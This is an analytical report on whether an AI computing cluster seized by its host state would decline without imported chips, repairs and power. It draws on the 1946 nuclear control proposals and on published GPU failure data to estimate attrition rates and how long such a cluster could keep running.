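# Would a Seized AI Cluster Stop Working Without Outside Chips, Maintenance and Power?

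## Why would anyone want a seized AI cluster to stop working?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors in one facility, connected by a fast network so that they can all work on a single task. Companies train AI models on clusters and run them on similar machines. Leading clusters cost so much that some researchers want countries to build them jointly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a plan for a partnership among countries that could not individually match American computing capacity. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) includes a smaller idea, a shared cluster for safety research, modelled on CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the International Space Station.

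Unlike the space station, a cluster has to stand on the territory of some state, the host state, which has police and soldiers nearby. A seizure occurs when the host takes physical control of the cluster against the will of its owners. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns of a slower version, in which a government rewrites the tax, energy or security rules once investors have committed their money and can no longer move the asset. In both cases, the other partners have paid for a machine that now benefits someone else. They would have less to fear if a seized cluster soon lost its value, and a host that knew this in advance might not bother to seize it.

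### The 1946 answer

Governments faced a similar problem at the start of the nuclear age. In January 1946, a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how nations could jointly control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. They finished in under eight weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) offered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* as "a place to begin", and it soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

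*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected relying on inspection alone. If nations may lawfully run reactors, an inspector has to determine what each reactor is for, which is hard to verify. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The report described the production plants as perhaps the most dangerous part of the system, because they make the material for bombs.

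International ownership dealt with secret diversion but not with open theft. Each of the Authority's plants would stand inside some nation, and a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against that nation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that the Authority's charter spread plants and stockpiles so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. The "real protection" was that if one nation seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind. Counter-seizure is when other states respond to a seizure in this way, by taking the shared facilities within their own borders.

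Dispersal was also meant to give other nations time to prepare. A seizure would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", visible to everyone, and the consultants reckoned that the thief would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. To leave less worth stealing, they also asked for plants designed to pose as little danger as possible, small stockpiles, and "denatured" material, meaning fuel adulterated so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it.

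Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, kept the dispersal of plants but made punishment central. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists the seizure of an Authority plant among the offences that should bring swift penalties, with no veto to protect the offender. Baruch was also more pessimistic about timing. He thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

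Nobody tried this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the plan won ten votes in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. So there is no record of how a host state behaves when it knows its neighbours hold matching plants.

### Why dispersal fits clusters badly

The idea of international control has reappeared in writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, explicitly revives the 1946 concept. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also brings back dispersal, in a design for a joint project to build AI with roughly human-level abilities. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. Each founding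 member would have access to a kill switch and hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Counter-seizure requires computing power to be roughly balanced among countries from the start, and it is far from balanced. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everybody else. A shared project could distribute its own machines more evenly, but if the United States seized its half under Forethought's split, the other half would be scattered across several countries, and the United States would also have its national clusters. Counter-seizure is weakest against the member with the most computing power at home, presumably the one the others worry about.

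Another difficulty is knowing how even the balance has to be. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, but that nobody knows of a similar plateau for AI. If they are right, a state may be safe enough with half as many bombs as its rival, but perhaps not with half as much computing power.

In 1946, a state that seized a reactor would still have had to make material and build weapons before the seizure changed anything, which would have given other states a year of warning. A cluster can do useful work on the day it is seized, provided that the host has people who can run it and a model or program to run. The seizure would still be a danger signal, but much of the delay that made the signal valuable would be gone. Even a successful counter-seizure would leave each state with its own fragment of the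 project, and so with the national rivalry that the partners had joined together to avoid.

Owners could also destroy a seized cluster, since data centres are fragile. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. The strikes broke the structures, interrupted the power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. But bombing a facility on another state's territory is an act of war, and partners might well be unwilling to do it. A cut-off, in which suppliers withhold parts, support, software or power, is much easier for them to carry out.

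### The claim behind a cut-off

The case for relying on a cut-off comes down to a claim with three parts:

1. A cluster needs inputs that its host state cannot provide for itself, such as replacement chips, the manufacturer's engineers and software, and in some places electricity.
2. The suppliers of these inputs can withhold them, and the host cannot get them from a smuggler, a rival supplier or a warehouse that it filled beforehand.
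3. The cluster loses its usefulness soon enough to spoil the plans for which the host seized it.

The claim fails if any one part fails. The last part is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the host wants. The usable window is the time after a seizure during which the cluster can still do what the host wants. A cluster that wore out in eighteen months would be enough for a government that wants to finish one training run, since it may need the machines for only a few months. It would not be enough for a government that wants the foundation of a national AI industry, which needs them for years.

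A cut-off is more like the consultants' lesser measures, small stockpiles and denatured fuel, than like counter-seizure, because it reduces what the thief gets and does not depend on others holding the same thing. Baruch had already told the United Nations that the public overestimated denaturing, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing in the sense the plan required is not technically possible, although people at the time believed it was. Safeguards that rely on chips' failure rates, or on chips built to stop working without permission, could also fail if the technical assumptions behind them are wrong.

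### What a cluster is made of

Whether the host could keep a cluster going depends first on where its parts come from.

An AI cluster runs on accelerators, which are processors built for the calculations used in training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Almost every host state has to import them. ORF Middle East (2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the highest-performance chips used in accelerators, and that Samsung in South Korea is the only other contract manufacturer of comparable scale. It also reports that the Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips at scale. Even Taiwan therefore depends on imported equipment to make these chips at scale.

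Accelerators sit in servers, computers that each hold a handful of them along with ordinary processors, memory, storage and power units. Servers mostly come from abroad too, although a fair number of countries can assemble them from imported parts. Servers slide into tall metal cabinets called racks. A competent metal workshop could make a plain rack, but the newest racks are imported, with power and cooling equipment built in for a particular server.

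The network's switches, cables and optical parts make separate computers into a cluster by letting their accelerators exchange results many times a second. The fastest equipment comes from a few specialised firms, so most hosts depend on outside suppliers for it. The ordinary fibre line that connects the building to the rest of the country is usually the host's own.

Some parts of a cooling system are easier to obtain than others. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts the power draw of a rack of accelerators at 30 to 250 kilowatts. Above 100 kilowatts, a rack needs liquid cooling because air is not enough. The water is local, and many countries make pumps and chillers or can buy them from several others. But the metal plates that carry coolant across each chip have to fit that chip's server, and they normally arrive with it.

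A cluster's electricity usually comes from inside the host state, either from its grid or from generators on the site. Large clusters need a lot of power, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security. The equipment that supplies the power, such as transformers, gas turbines and backup batteries, is often imported. Some hosts also import fuel or electricity.

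Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts and controls the device. The manufacturer, nearly always an outside company, supplies the firmware and normally signs it cryptographically so that the device will reject a substitute. Firmware already on the device keeps working when updates stop.

The last group is the operators, the companies and technicians who run the data centre. They can be both local and foreign, since a technician may live nearby but work for a foreign firm. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which was used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 56% by value. These figures are rough, because no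 operator could be identified for 36% of the value. The host state can claim legal authority over a data centre because of its location, and the operator's home government can claim it because of the company's nationality. But the paper distinguishes a legal claim from control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. After a seizure, the host would have the building, but the home government could order the company to stop helping, and the local technicians might or might not keep working.

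Electricity is the input on this list that a cluster needs every second, and the one the host most often controls. Outsiders control the supply of new chips, but the host already has a building full of them and needs more only as the old ones break. So for most hosts, a cut-off would prevent replacement without switching anything off. Its effect would depend on how quickly the installed equipment wears out, jams or goes out of date.

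### Three kinds of loss

A seized cluster can lose value in three ways, and people who argue about cut-offs sometimes run them together.

The simplest way a seized cluster can decline is for its chips to fail. The attrition rate is the share of working accelerators permanently lost per year when nobody replaces them. A cluster can also lose output while all its chips still run, because each chip does less useful work. Faults may interrupt jobs more often, a bad cable may leave working processors idle, or unmaintained software may fail to run the newest kinds of model. Finally, a cluster can work as well as it did on the day of the seizure and still shrink as a share of the world's computing power, because everyone else keeps building.

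A cluster's output is N × u, where N is the number of working accelerators and u is the useful work each one does. Its share of the world's computing power is N × u ÷ W, where W is the world total. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, and after a year 95,000 still work, each doing 80% of what it did before. Output has fallen to 76% of the original. If the world's computing power has doubled in the same year, the cluster's share has fallen to 38% of what it was.

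Most of that last drop would have happened without any broken parts. A perfectly maintained cluster would have fallen to 50% in the same year, and so would one still in the hands of its owners, unless they bought more chips. The cut-off prevents the host from buying more.

Which loss matters depends on what a state wants to do with the cluster. If it wants to run an existing model for its own army or police, it needs a certain amount of output and can tolerate a shrinking share as long as N × u stays high enough. If it wants to build a stronger model than its rivals, it can fall behind even if it loses no chips.

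## How often do AI chips fail, and how many failures are permanent?

Large AI clusters break down every few hours, but most of these breakdowns are interruptions, faults that stop a computing job whether or not they destroy any hardware. Only permanent failures, which leave a part unusable until someone repairs or replaces it, reduce the number of working accelerators. Frequent breakdowns therefore don't by themselves show that the chips would soon wear out, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of this.

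Failures can be far more frequent than permanent failures. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through faults, cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. If each of those failures had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost all 1,024 in about eleven months.

Interruptions are common because companies train large models synchronously. The GPUs split each step of the calculation and wait for one another before starting the next, so a single bad GPU, cable or program halts all of them. The job then goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeats the work done since. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) puts the failure rate for a job of that size at one every 18 minutes. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training.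 The team, mostly engineers at Meta, raised this to 80% by changing the software to restart only the group of GPUs that contained the fault, although the chips failed as often as before.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

The best-known failure data for AI chips come from a training run that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The job ran on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops for maintenance such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor.

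Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, turned these counts into an annual failure rate of about 9%. The calculation is short:

- (148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

Shilov then puts the three-year figure at about 27%, which is three times 9%. If 9% of the surviving GPUs failed each year, the three-year loss would be about 25%.

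The arithmetic is correct, but 220 is the number of times a GPU or its memory stopped the job, not the number of dead chips. A GPU that stopped the job four times would add four to the total. A GPU that worked again after a restart would count the same as one that Meta threw away.

However, the total leaves out any GPU that died between jobs or failed a health check while idle, so 9% is not strictly an upper limit on the share of GPUs lost. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but that doesn't mean few GPUs broke, because automated software can swap in a spare server and leave the broken one for a technician. The 9% figure is still much more likely to be too high than too low, because GPUs that fail repeatedly are so common.

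In a later Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to just seven servers. The whole run had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, the calculation that gives 9% for the Llama 3 run gives 3.2% for this one. Meta had fixed some specific faults and was isolating unreliable GPUs more aggressively. Isolation lowers the interruption rate by taking GPUs out of service, so the fall from 9% to 3.2% does not show that Meta lost fewer of them. A host state without replacements might prefer to keep its unreliable GPUs and put up with the interruptions.

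Meta's table of Llama 3 interruptions wrongly gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and Shilov repeats the error. The correct share is 35.3%. The table's other percentages are correct, so the column adds up to only about 95%. Perhaps somebody swapped two digits of the total, since 148 is 30.1% of 491. The mistake carries over into the paper's statement that GPU issues made up 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. The six GPU categories add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%. The 9% figure is unaffected because it uses the counts, although including all six categories would raise it to 11%.

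### Restart, reset or replace?

Whether the host loses a chip to a fault depends on what it takes to fix it. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from "fatal" failures, which require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites two measurements of how common non-fatal failures are. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

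The other 77% of ByteDance's failures did not necessarily destroy hardware. A "fatal" failure in this sense may need only a reset. Software bugs can also stop a job, and restarting does not fix them. An operator with spare machines also has good reason to replace a suspect server without checking whether a restart would fix it, because thousands of other GPUs sit idle in the meantime. This may partly explain why the two percentages are so far apart, and neither can be converted into an attrition rate.

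*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the AI cluster software company Lablup, lists seven Nvidia error codes with their prescribed remedies. For three of them, including a memory error that the GPU has contained, restarting the program is enough. Another three require a GPU reset: two kinds of fault in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, and a timeout in the small processor that manages the GPU. The seventh, for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server can no longer reach it, requires rebooting the server. Replacing the GPU is not the first remedy for any of the seven, though it may be necessary if a fault persists after a reboot.

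The most detailed public record of these errors comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses Delta's logs from January 2022 to May 2024. Its main results cover 400 A40s and 448 A100s, which are one generation older than the H100. These 848 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per GPU per year. A server ran for an average of 67 hours between errors.

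Nearly all of these errors were temporary. Cui and colleagues estimate that a failed server returned to service after 0.3 hours on average. Most of that time was spent waiting for the server's other jobs to finish and then rebooting it. That made a typical server available 99.5% of the time. Some incidents lasted much longer. One server was out of use for 23 hours because a GPU's management processor had hung.

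A few GPUs also produced most of the errors. About 61% of all errors were "uncontained" memory errors, and a single GPU generated 99% of those. One such error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset. Another 30% came from the unit that manages access to memory, and a bug in a user's program can cause that type of error on a healthy chip.

Delta seems to have lost very few GPUs. Six had memory errors that the hardware could not correct, and four had failures in the mechanism that replaces a bad row of memory with a spare one. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced these. Four had uncontained memory errors. The groups may overlap, so between 6 and 14 GPUs had serious memory faults in roughly 2,000 GPU-years. If the operators replaced all of them, the loss was 0.3% to 0.7% a year, with at least 4,500 logged errors for every GPU replaced. This loss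 rate is a minimum because it leaves out any GPU that the operators replaced for a fault outside its memory.

Repairs take much longer than reboots. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI platform at a very large operator. Three of the paper's four authors work at Meta. Tickets confined to one layer of the system, such as hardware or firmware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve. The 528 tickets that ran through all four layers, from hardware up to the software that schedules repairs, took 36.5 days. An operator with intact supply lines therefore lost the use of some machines for weeks, even when their parts could be saved.

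### IBM's 2–5% a month

Papers on AI hardware also quote a much more alarming number, that 2–5% of nodes suffer hardware failures each month. One example is *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper about keeping AI models available when chips fail. The number comes from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which describes IBM's Vela and Blue Vela clusters.

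This rate is per node, and a node is a whole server with many parts besides GPUs. If each node holds eight GPUs and every hardware failure destroys exactly one of them, a cluster would lose 3% to 7.5% of its GPUs a year. The true loss is almost certainly lower, because some of the failures must involve other parts and some GPUs recover after a reset.

At least one higher figure does refer to GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that training the language model BLOOM on 384 GPUs involved one or two GPU failures a week, an annual rate of 14% to 27%. The cluster was small, and these failures may again include GPUs that recovered after a reset, so this is weak evidence that a modern cluster would lose chips at that rate.

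### Do data-centre GPUs last only three years?

The most pessimistic claim about lifespan is that a data-centre GPU in heavy use typically lasts one or two years, and "three years at the most". It comes from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who was quoted in a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. Shilov reported the post in the same article as the 9% figure. He could not verify who the architect was, but he thought the claim had merit because chips that draw 700 watts or more are under real physical stress.

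Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quotation and suspects it came from Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. People earning hundreds of dollars an hour for their expertise have an incentive to sound certain. Goedecke also points out that someone who knew how fast Google's GPUs failed would probably have given the rate, not a rough guess at the maximum.

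The claim is inconsistent with the other figure in Shilov's article, a 9% annual failure rate. At that rate, about three-quarters of the GPUs would still be working after three years, and more than half after seven.

Much better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of data from Titan's 18,688 GPUs. It concludes that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away.

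Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke read the survival rates for the bottom cage off the study's charts. More than 95% of those GPUs survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the positions nearest the cold air, and more than 60% in the positions furthest from it. That is a loss of less than 2% a year in the coolest positions and up to about 8% in the warmest.

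He chose the bottom cage to exclude GPUs with poor cooling, so the average for the whole machine was worse. *SSH-Net* (2026) applies a new statistical method to the Titan records, and its data can be used to estimate that average. The cleaned data cover 19,319 GPUs, more than Titan could hold at once, because they include replacements. For 3,093 of them the first failure was a "double-bit" memory error, which the GPU can detect but not correct, and for 1,127 it was a loss of contact with the server. Together, these 4,220 GPUs make up 22% of the total. Over roughly 100,000 GPU-years, that is a failure rate of about 4% a year.

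This 4% probably overstates the rate of permanent loss. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the two errors as ones that "can lead to GPU replacement", which implies that some of the affected GPUs stayed in service. Titan's operators also had to rework its GPUs three times because of manufacturing problems, twice with the mechanical assembly and once with the circuit boards.

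Titan's GPUs lasted as long as they did partly because somebody could supply corrected parts when a defect appeared. A host state might seize a batch with a similar defect, and it would have nobody to supply corrected parts.

Several statements about old chips still in service also contradict the three-year limit. Goedecke collects them:

- Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at "100% utilization".
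- In February 2026, the head of Amazon Web Services said that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020.
- Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, ran more than 27,000 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had bought a second set.
- An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News reported a failure rate below 20% over six years on an academic cluster, which would be less than 4% a year.

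These examples are weaker evidence than the Titan data. Eight-year-old TPUs that still work don't show how many of the original batch have failed, and Amazon could truthfully say it had never retired an A100 server even if it had replaced individual GPUs inside. Still, these examples would be surprising if GPUs rarely lasted more than three years. Operators do often scrap working GPUs at about that age because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, which may be why the claim that GPUs physically wear out by then became believable. A host that could not buy newer GPUs would keep the old ones running.

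### Are newer chips less reliable?

Titan's GPUs were much simpler than those in a modern AI cluster and drew less power, so their survival rates may no longer apply.

Comparisons between recent generations give mixed results. *TrainMover* cites data in which H100s ran twice as long between failures as A100s. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU, possibly because each H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 had 40. Both findings could be true, since memory errors are only one type of failure. Memory seems to cause a growing share of interruptions at Meta. It was the second-largest cause in the Llama 3 run and the largest in the later run on 32,000 GPUs.

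Delta's 320 H100s averaged 4,114 hours between errors, far longer than the older GPUs, but this evidence is inconclusive because the H100s had recently arrived and were idle most of the time. Cui and colleagues attribute the low error rate to this light use. They were more concerned by ten uncorrectable memory errors and five failed row replacements, which they had not expected so early.

For Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, Lablup provides field data from a South Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs that was training a language model in late 2025. It recorded 17 failure events in 55 days. Scaled up to a year, that is 22 events per 100 GPUs, which would be a frightening attrition rate if the events were dead chips. Ten of the 17 had Nvidia error codes:

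| Event | Count | Prescribed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink fault | 5 | Reset the GPU |
| Contained memory error | 2 | Restart the program |
| GPU off the bus | 2 | Reboot the server |
| Management processor timeout | 1 | Reset the GPU |

The other seven were two machines that could not be reached over the network and five miscellaneous problems such as slow performance. If both of the GPUs that fell off the bus had eventually needed replacing, the annual loss would have been 2.6%, but two events are too few for a reliable estimate. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of training jobs because of faults or slowness.

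These were ordinary servers with eight GPUs each. Nvidia's larger Blackwell systems connect 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, and comparable public failure counts for these racks are hard to find, as they are for any new design. Kulkarni and colleagues had four years of tickets for an established platform but no production incidents for its successor, so they had to work out the likely fault paths from design documents. A leak or a bad connection in a 72-GPU rack could plausibly disable more chips at once than the same fault in an eight-GPU server. The rates for older servers are a weak guide to the racks, but the best available until operators publish data.

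### Low, middle and high attrition rates

No large operator in these studies reports its attrition rate, but the available evidence supports a range:

| Case | Attrition rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% a year | GPUs with serious memory faults on Delta (0.3–0.7% a year, from Cui and colleagues), rounded up to allow for other faults |
| Middle | 4% a year | First serious errors on Titan (about 4% a year, from the counts in *SSH-Net*); interruptions from GPUs and their memory in Meta's later run (3.2%, from Salpekar and colleagues) |
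| High | 9% a year | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, treating every one as a dead chip; the warmest positions in Titan's bottom cage (up to about 8%, from Goedecke) |

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 in the first year in the low case, 4,000 in the middle case and 9,000 in the high case. For a well-run cluster, the true rate probably lies between the low and middle cases, because both sources for the middle case count GPUs that later returned to service. The high case requires either very bad luck or bad conditions. BLOOM's 14–27% is higher still, but it comes from one small cluster, which is too little evidence to plan around.

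The range covers only GPUs. In the Llama 3 run, Meta attributed 21 of the unexpected interruptions to other server parts, such as network cards, power supplies and drives. With eight GPUs per server, those faults would have idled up to 168 healthy GPUs until someone fixed the servers, which is not far below the 220 interruptions from GPUs and their memory. Most of these parts are easier to buy than a GPU, but a host that could not get them would lose working GPUs faster than the table shows.

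Every rate in the table also comes from an operator that had spare parts, the manufacturer's help and staff who knew the machine. The host state might have none of these. Poor cooling could do the most damage. Among Titan GPUs in the same cage and doing the same kind of work, those in the warmest positions failed several times as fast as those in the coolest. A host that ran its cooling badly could raise a cluster's attrition rate from low to high, even with the same chips.

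## How long could a cluster run without spare parts?

Chip failures alone would take years to ruin a seized cluster, but they could ruin it in months or even weeks if the host cannot repair the machines that hold the chips.

The simplest model assumes that the same share of the surviving accelerators fails each year and that no replacements arrive. The number still working after t years is then

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−rt)

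where N₀ is the number working at the time of the seizure and r is the attrition rate. Half of them have failed after 0.693 ÷ r years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the low, middle and high attrition rates give these results:

| Attrition rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 99,000 | 97,000 | 95,100 | 69 years |
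| 4% a year | 96,100 | 88,700 | 81,900 | 17 years |
| 9% a year | 91,400 | 76,300 | 63,800 | 7.7 years |

The 69-year figure means that, at a 1% annual failure rate, something other than chip failure would end the cluster's usefulness. It is not a prediction, since nobody has run a GPU for nearly that long. Even at 9%, a host would finish a six-month training run with about 95,600 accelerators still working. Over three years at that rate, the cluster would do 88% of the work it would have done with no failures.

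These figures assume that the host keeps every surviving chip in use, which is only possible if it can repair servers.

### What happens to the other chips in a broken server?

If the host abandons an eight-chip server when its first chip fails, each failure removes eight chips, so the cluster shrinks at a rate of 8r. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering training jobs after faults, uses the same mathematics. It gives the probability that an eight-GPU server fails within H hours as 1 − e^(−8H/T), where T is the average time between failures of a single GPU.

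More generally, if every failure costs the host k chips, half the cluster is gone after 0.693 ÷ (k × r) years:

| What the host discards when one chip fails | Half gone at 1% a year | At 4% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | 69 years | 17 years | 7.7 years |
| A four-chip tray | 17 years | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| An eight-chip server | 8.7 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| A 72-chip rack | 1 year | 88 days | 39 days |

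Whether the host can repair machines changes how long the cluster could run by a factor of 72, while the uncertainty about how often chips fail changes it by a factor of 9. At 9% attrition, a host that abandoned whole racks instead of repairing them would get only as much total work from the cluster as the full cluster does in 56 days.

A competent host would reuse working chips from broken servers. If technicians can move single chips between servers, the 91,400 chips that survive the first year at a 9% annual failure rate will fill about 11,400 of the original 12,500 servers, leaving the other 1,100 as a source of parts. The cluster's half-life then returns to nearly 7.7 years, though any parts the technicians break would shorten it.

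How long the cluster could run depends on the smallest part its operators can swap. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 rack as having 72 GPUs in 18 trays, with two boards per tray and two GPUs and one ordinary processor per board. A technician who can only swap whole trays loses four GPUs per failure. One who can combine good boards from two broken trays loses only two, so at a 9% annual GPU failure rate, half the GPUs would be lost after 3.9 years. Saving the remaining good GPU on a broken board would probably require a specialist repair shop.

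### Can a server or rack keep working with a dead chip?

The host may not need to move any hardware, because software can often work around a dead chip. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system for running trained models on damaged servers. Its simulated test used eight servers with eight H100s each and disabled GPUs at random, following a record of real cloud outages. The two models in the test normally need all eight GPUs in a server, but after each loss the system rearranged the model across the remaining GPUs and kept running.

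Training is harder to keep running when GPUs fail. Large training jobs usually rely on tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer of the model among a group of closely connected GPUs. If one GPU in the group dies, the others cannot finish the layer. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University calculated that a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64 would lose 6% of its capacity if 0.1% of its GPUs died. That is because 32 dead GPUs in 32 different groups would idle about 2,000. The paper also gives a figure of nearly 10% for the loss.

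At an attrition rate of 9%, a seized cluster without replacements would reach 0.1% dead in four days.

Arfeen and colleagues propose that when some GPUs in a group fail, the rest keep training on a smaller share of the data. They simulated 32,000 GPUs in groups of 32, with up to 0.4% of them dead. Dropping every copy of the model that contained a dead GPU reduced the cluster's output by up to 12%. Their method reduced the loss to 3%, or to less than 1% if the rack could also supply the surviving GPUs with up to 30% more power to run faster. To train without pausing, the cluster needed 90 spare racks if it dropped whole copies, 16 with their method, and none with their method and extra power.

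The simulation assumed that broken hardware returned to service within five days. Without repairs, a cluster losing 9% of its GPUs a year would have more than 0.4% of them dead after about 16 days. The host would then have to combine the software with cannibalisation. It could use the software to keep lightly damaged racks running and strip the badly damaged ones for parts.

The GB300 rack should physically tolerate a dead GPU, because each GPU has its own link to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so the other 71 can still reach one another. The rack's shared parts are a bigger worry. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported reliability problems with the earlier GB200 rack, including downtime from its backplane, the assembly that connects the trays. A backplane fault can affect many healthy GPUs at once, and the obvious source of a replacement is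 another rack.

### How far would a stockpile go?

A host with spare chips could postpone the decline. Spares equal to 10% of the example cluster would be 10,000 chips. At a loss rate of 9% a year, a full cluster loses 9,000 chips annually, so the spares would last about 1.1 years. They would last 2.5 years at 4% and ten years at 1%. Once they ran out, the cluster would shrink at the same rate as one without spares. At 9%, it would be down to half its chips after 8.8 years instead of 7.7.

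Working clusters already keep some spares. Lablup's South Korean cluster had three spare servers for the 60 servers running its training job. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), an account of running language models on second-hand GPUs, reports 10% extra capacity.

Simulations help operators decide how many spares to buy. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) models a training job that needs 4,096 servers. The job starts with 16 extra servers, called warm standbys, that can take over immediately. Further replacements come first from a working pool of idle machines, then from a spare pool of machines that are busy with other jobs. Failed servers go through a two-hour automatic repair, and some then need a two-day manual repair. If both pools are empty, the job stalls until a server returns.

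Using illustrative settings, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that a working pool of 4,160 servers was enough for a job that required 4,096. The time needed to restart the job mattered much more than the number of spares. They caution that this result depends partly on their assumption of short repair times, which would fail in a cut-off because servers that needed unobtainable parts could not be repaired.

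The default setup has 264 spare servers beyond the 4,096, counting both pools. With eight chips per server and 9% of chips failing each year, those spares would last 33 days if the host discarded a whole server whenever one of its chips failed. If the host instead took the spares apart and used their chips one at a time, they would last almost nine months.

Partners who planned to rely on a cut-off could keep the spare parts outside the host state, much as the 1946 consultants wanted to keep stockpiles of nuclear material small. This would make repairs slower in normal times.

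### What if chips fail faster as they age?

The model assumes a constant attrition rate. Engineers often expect a "bathtub curve" instead, with many failures when equipment is new, few in the middle of its life and many again as it wears out.

Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, shows how sharply failures can rise as a cluster ages. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that it had about one failure every seven days early on, which was better than its operators had projected. Failures began to rise in July 2015, after about two and a half years of operation. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, it would lose 23% of its nodes in a year, well above the high case.

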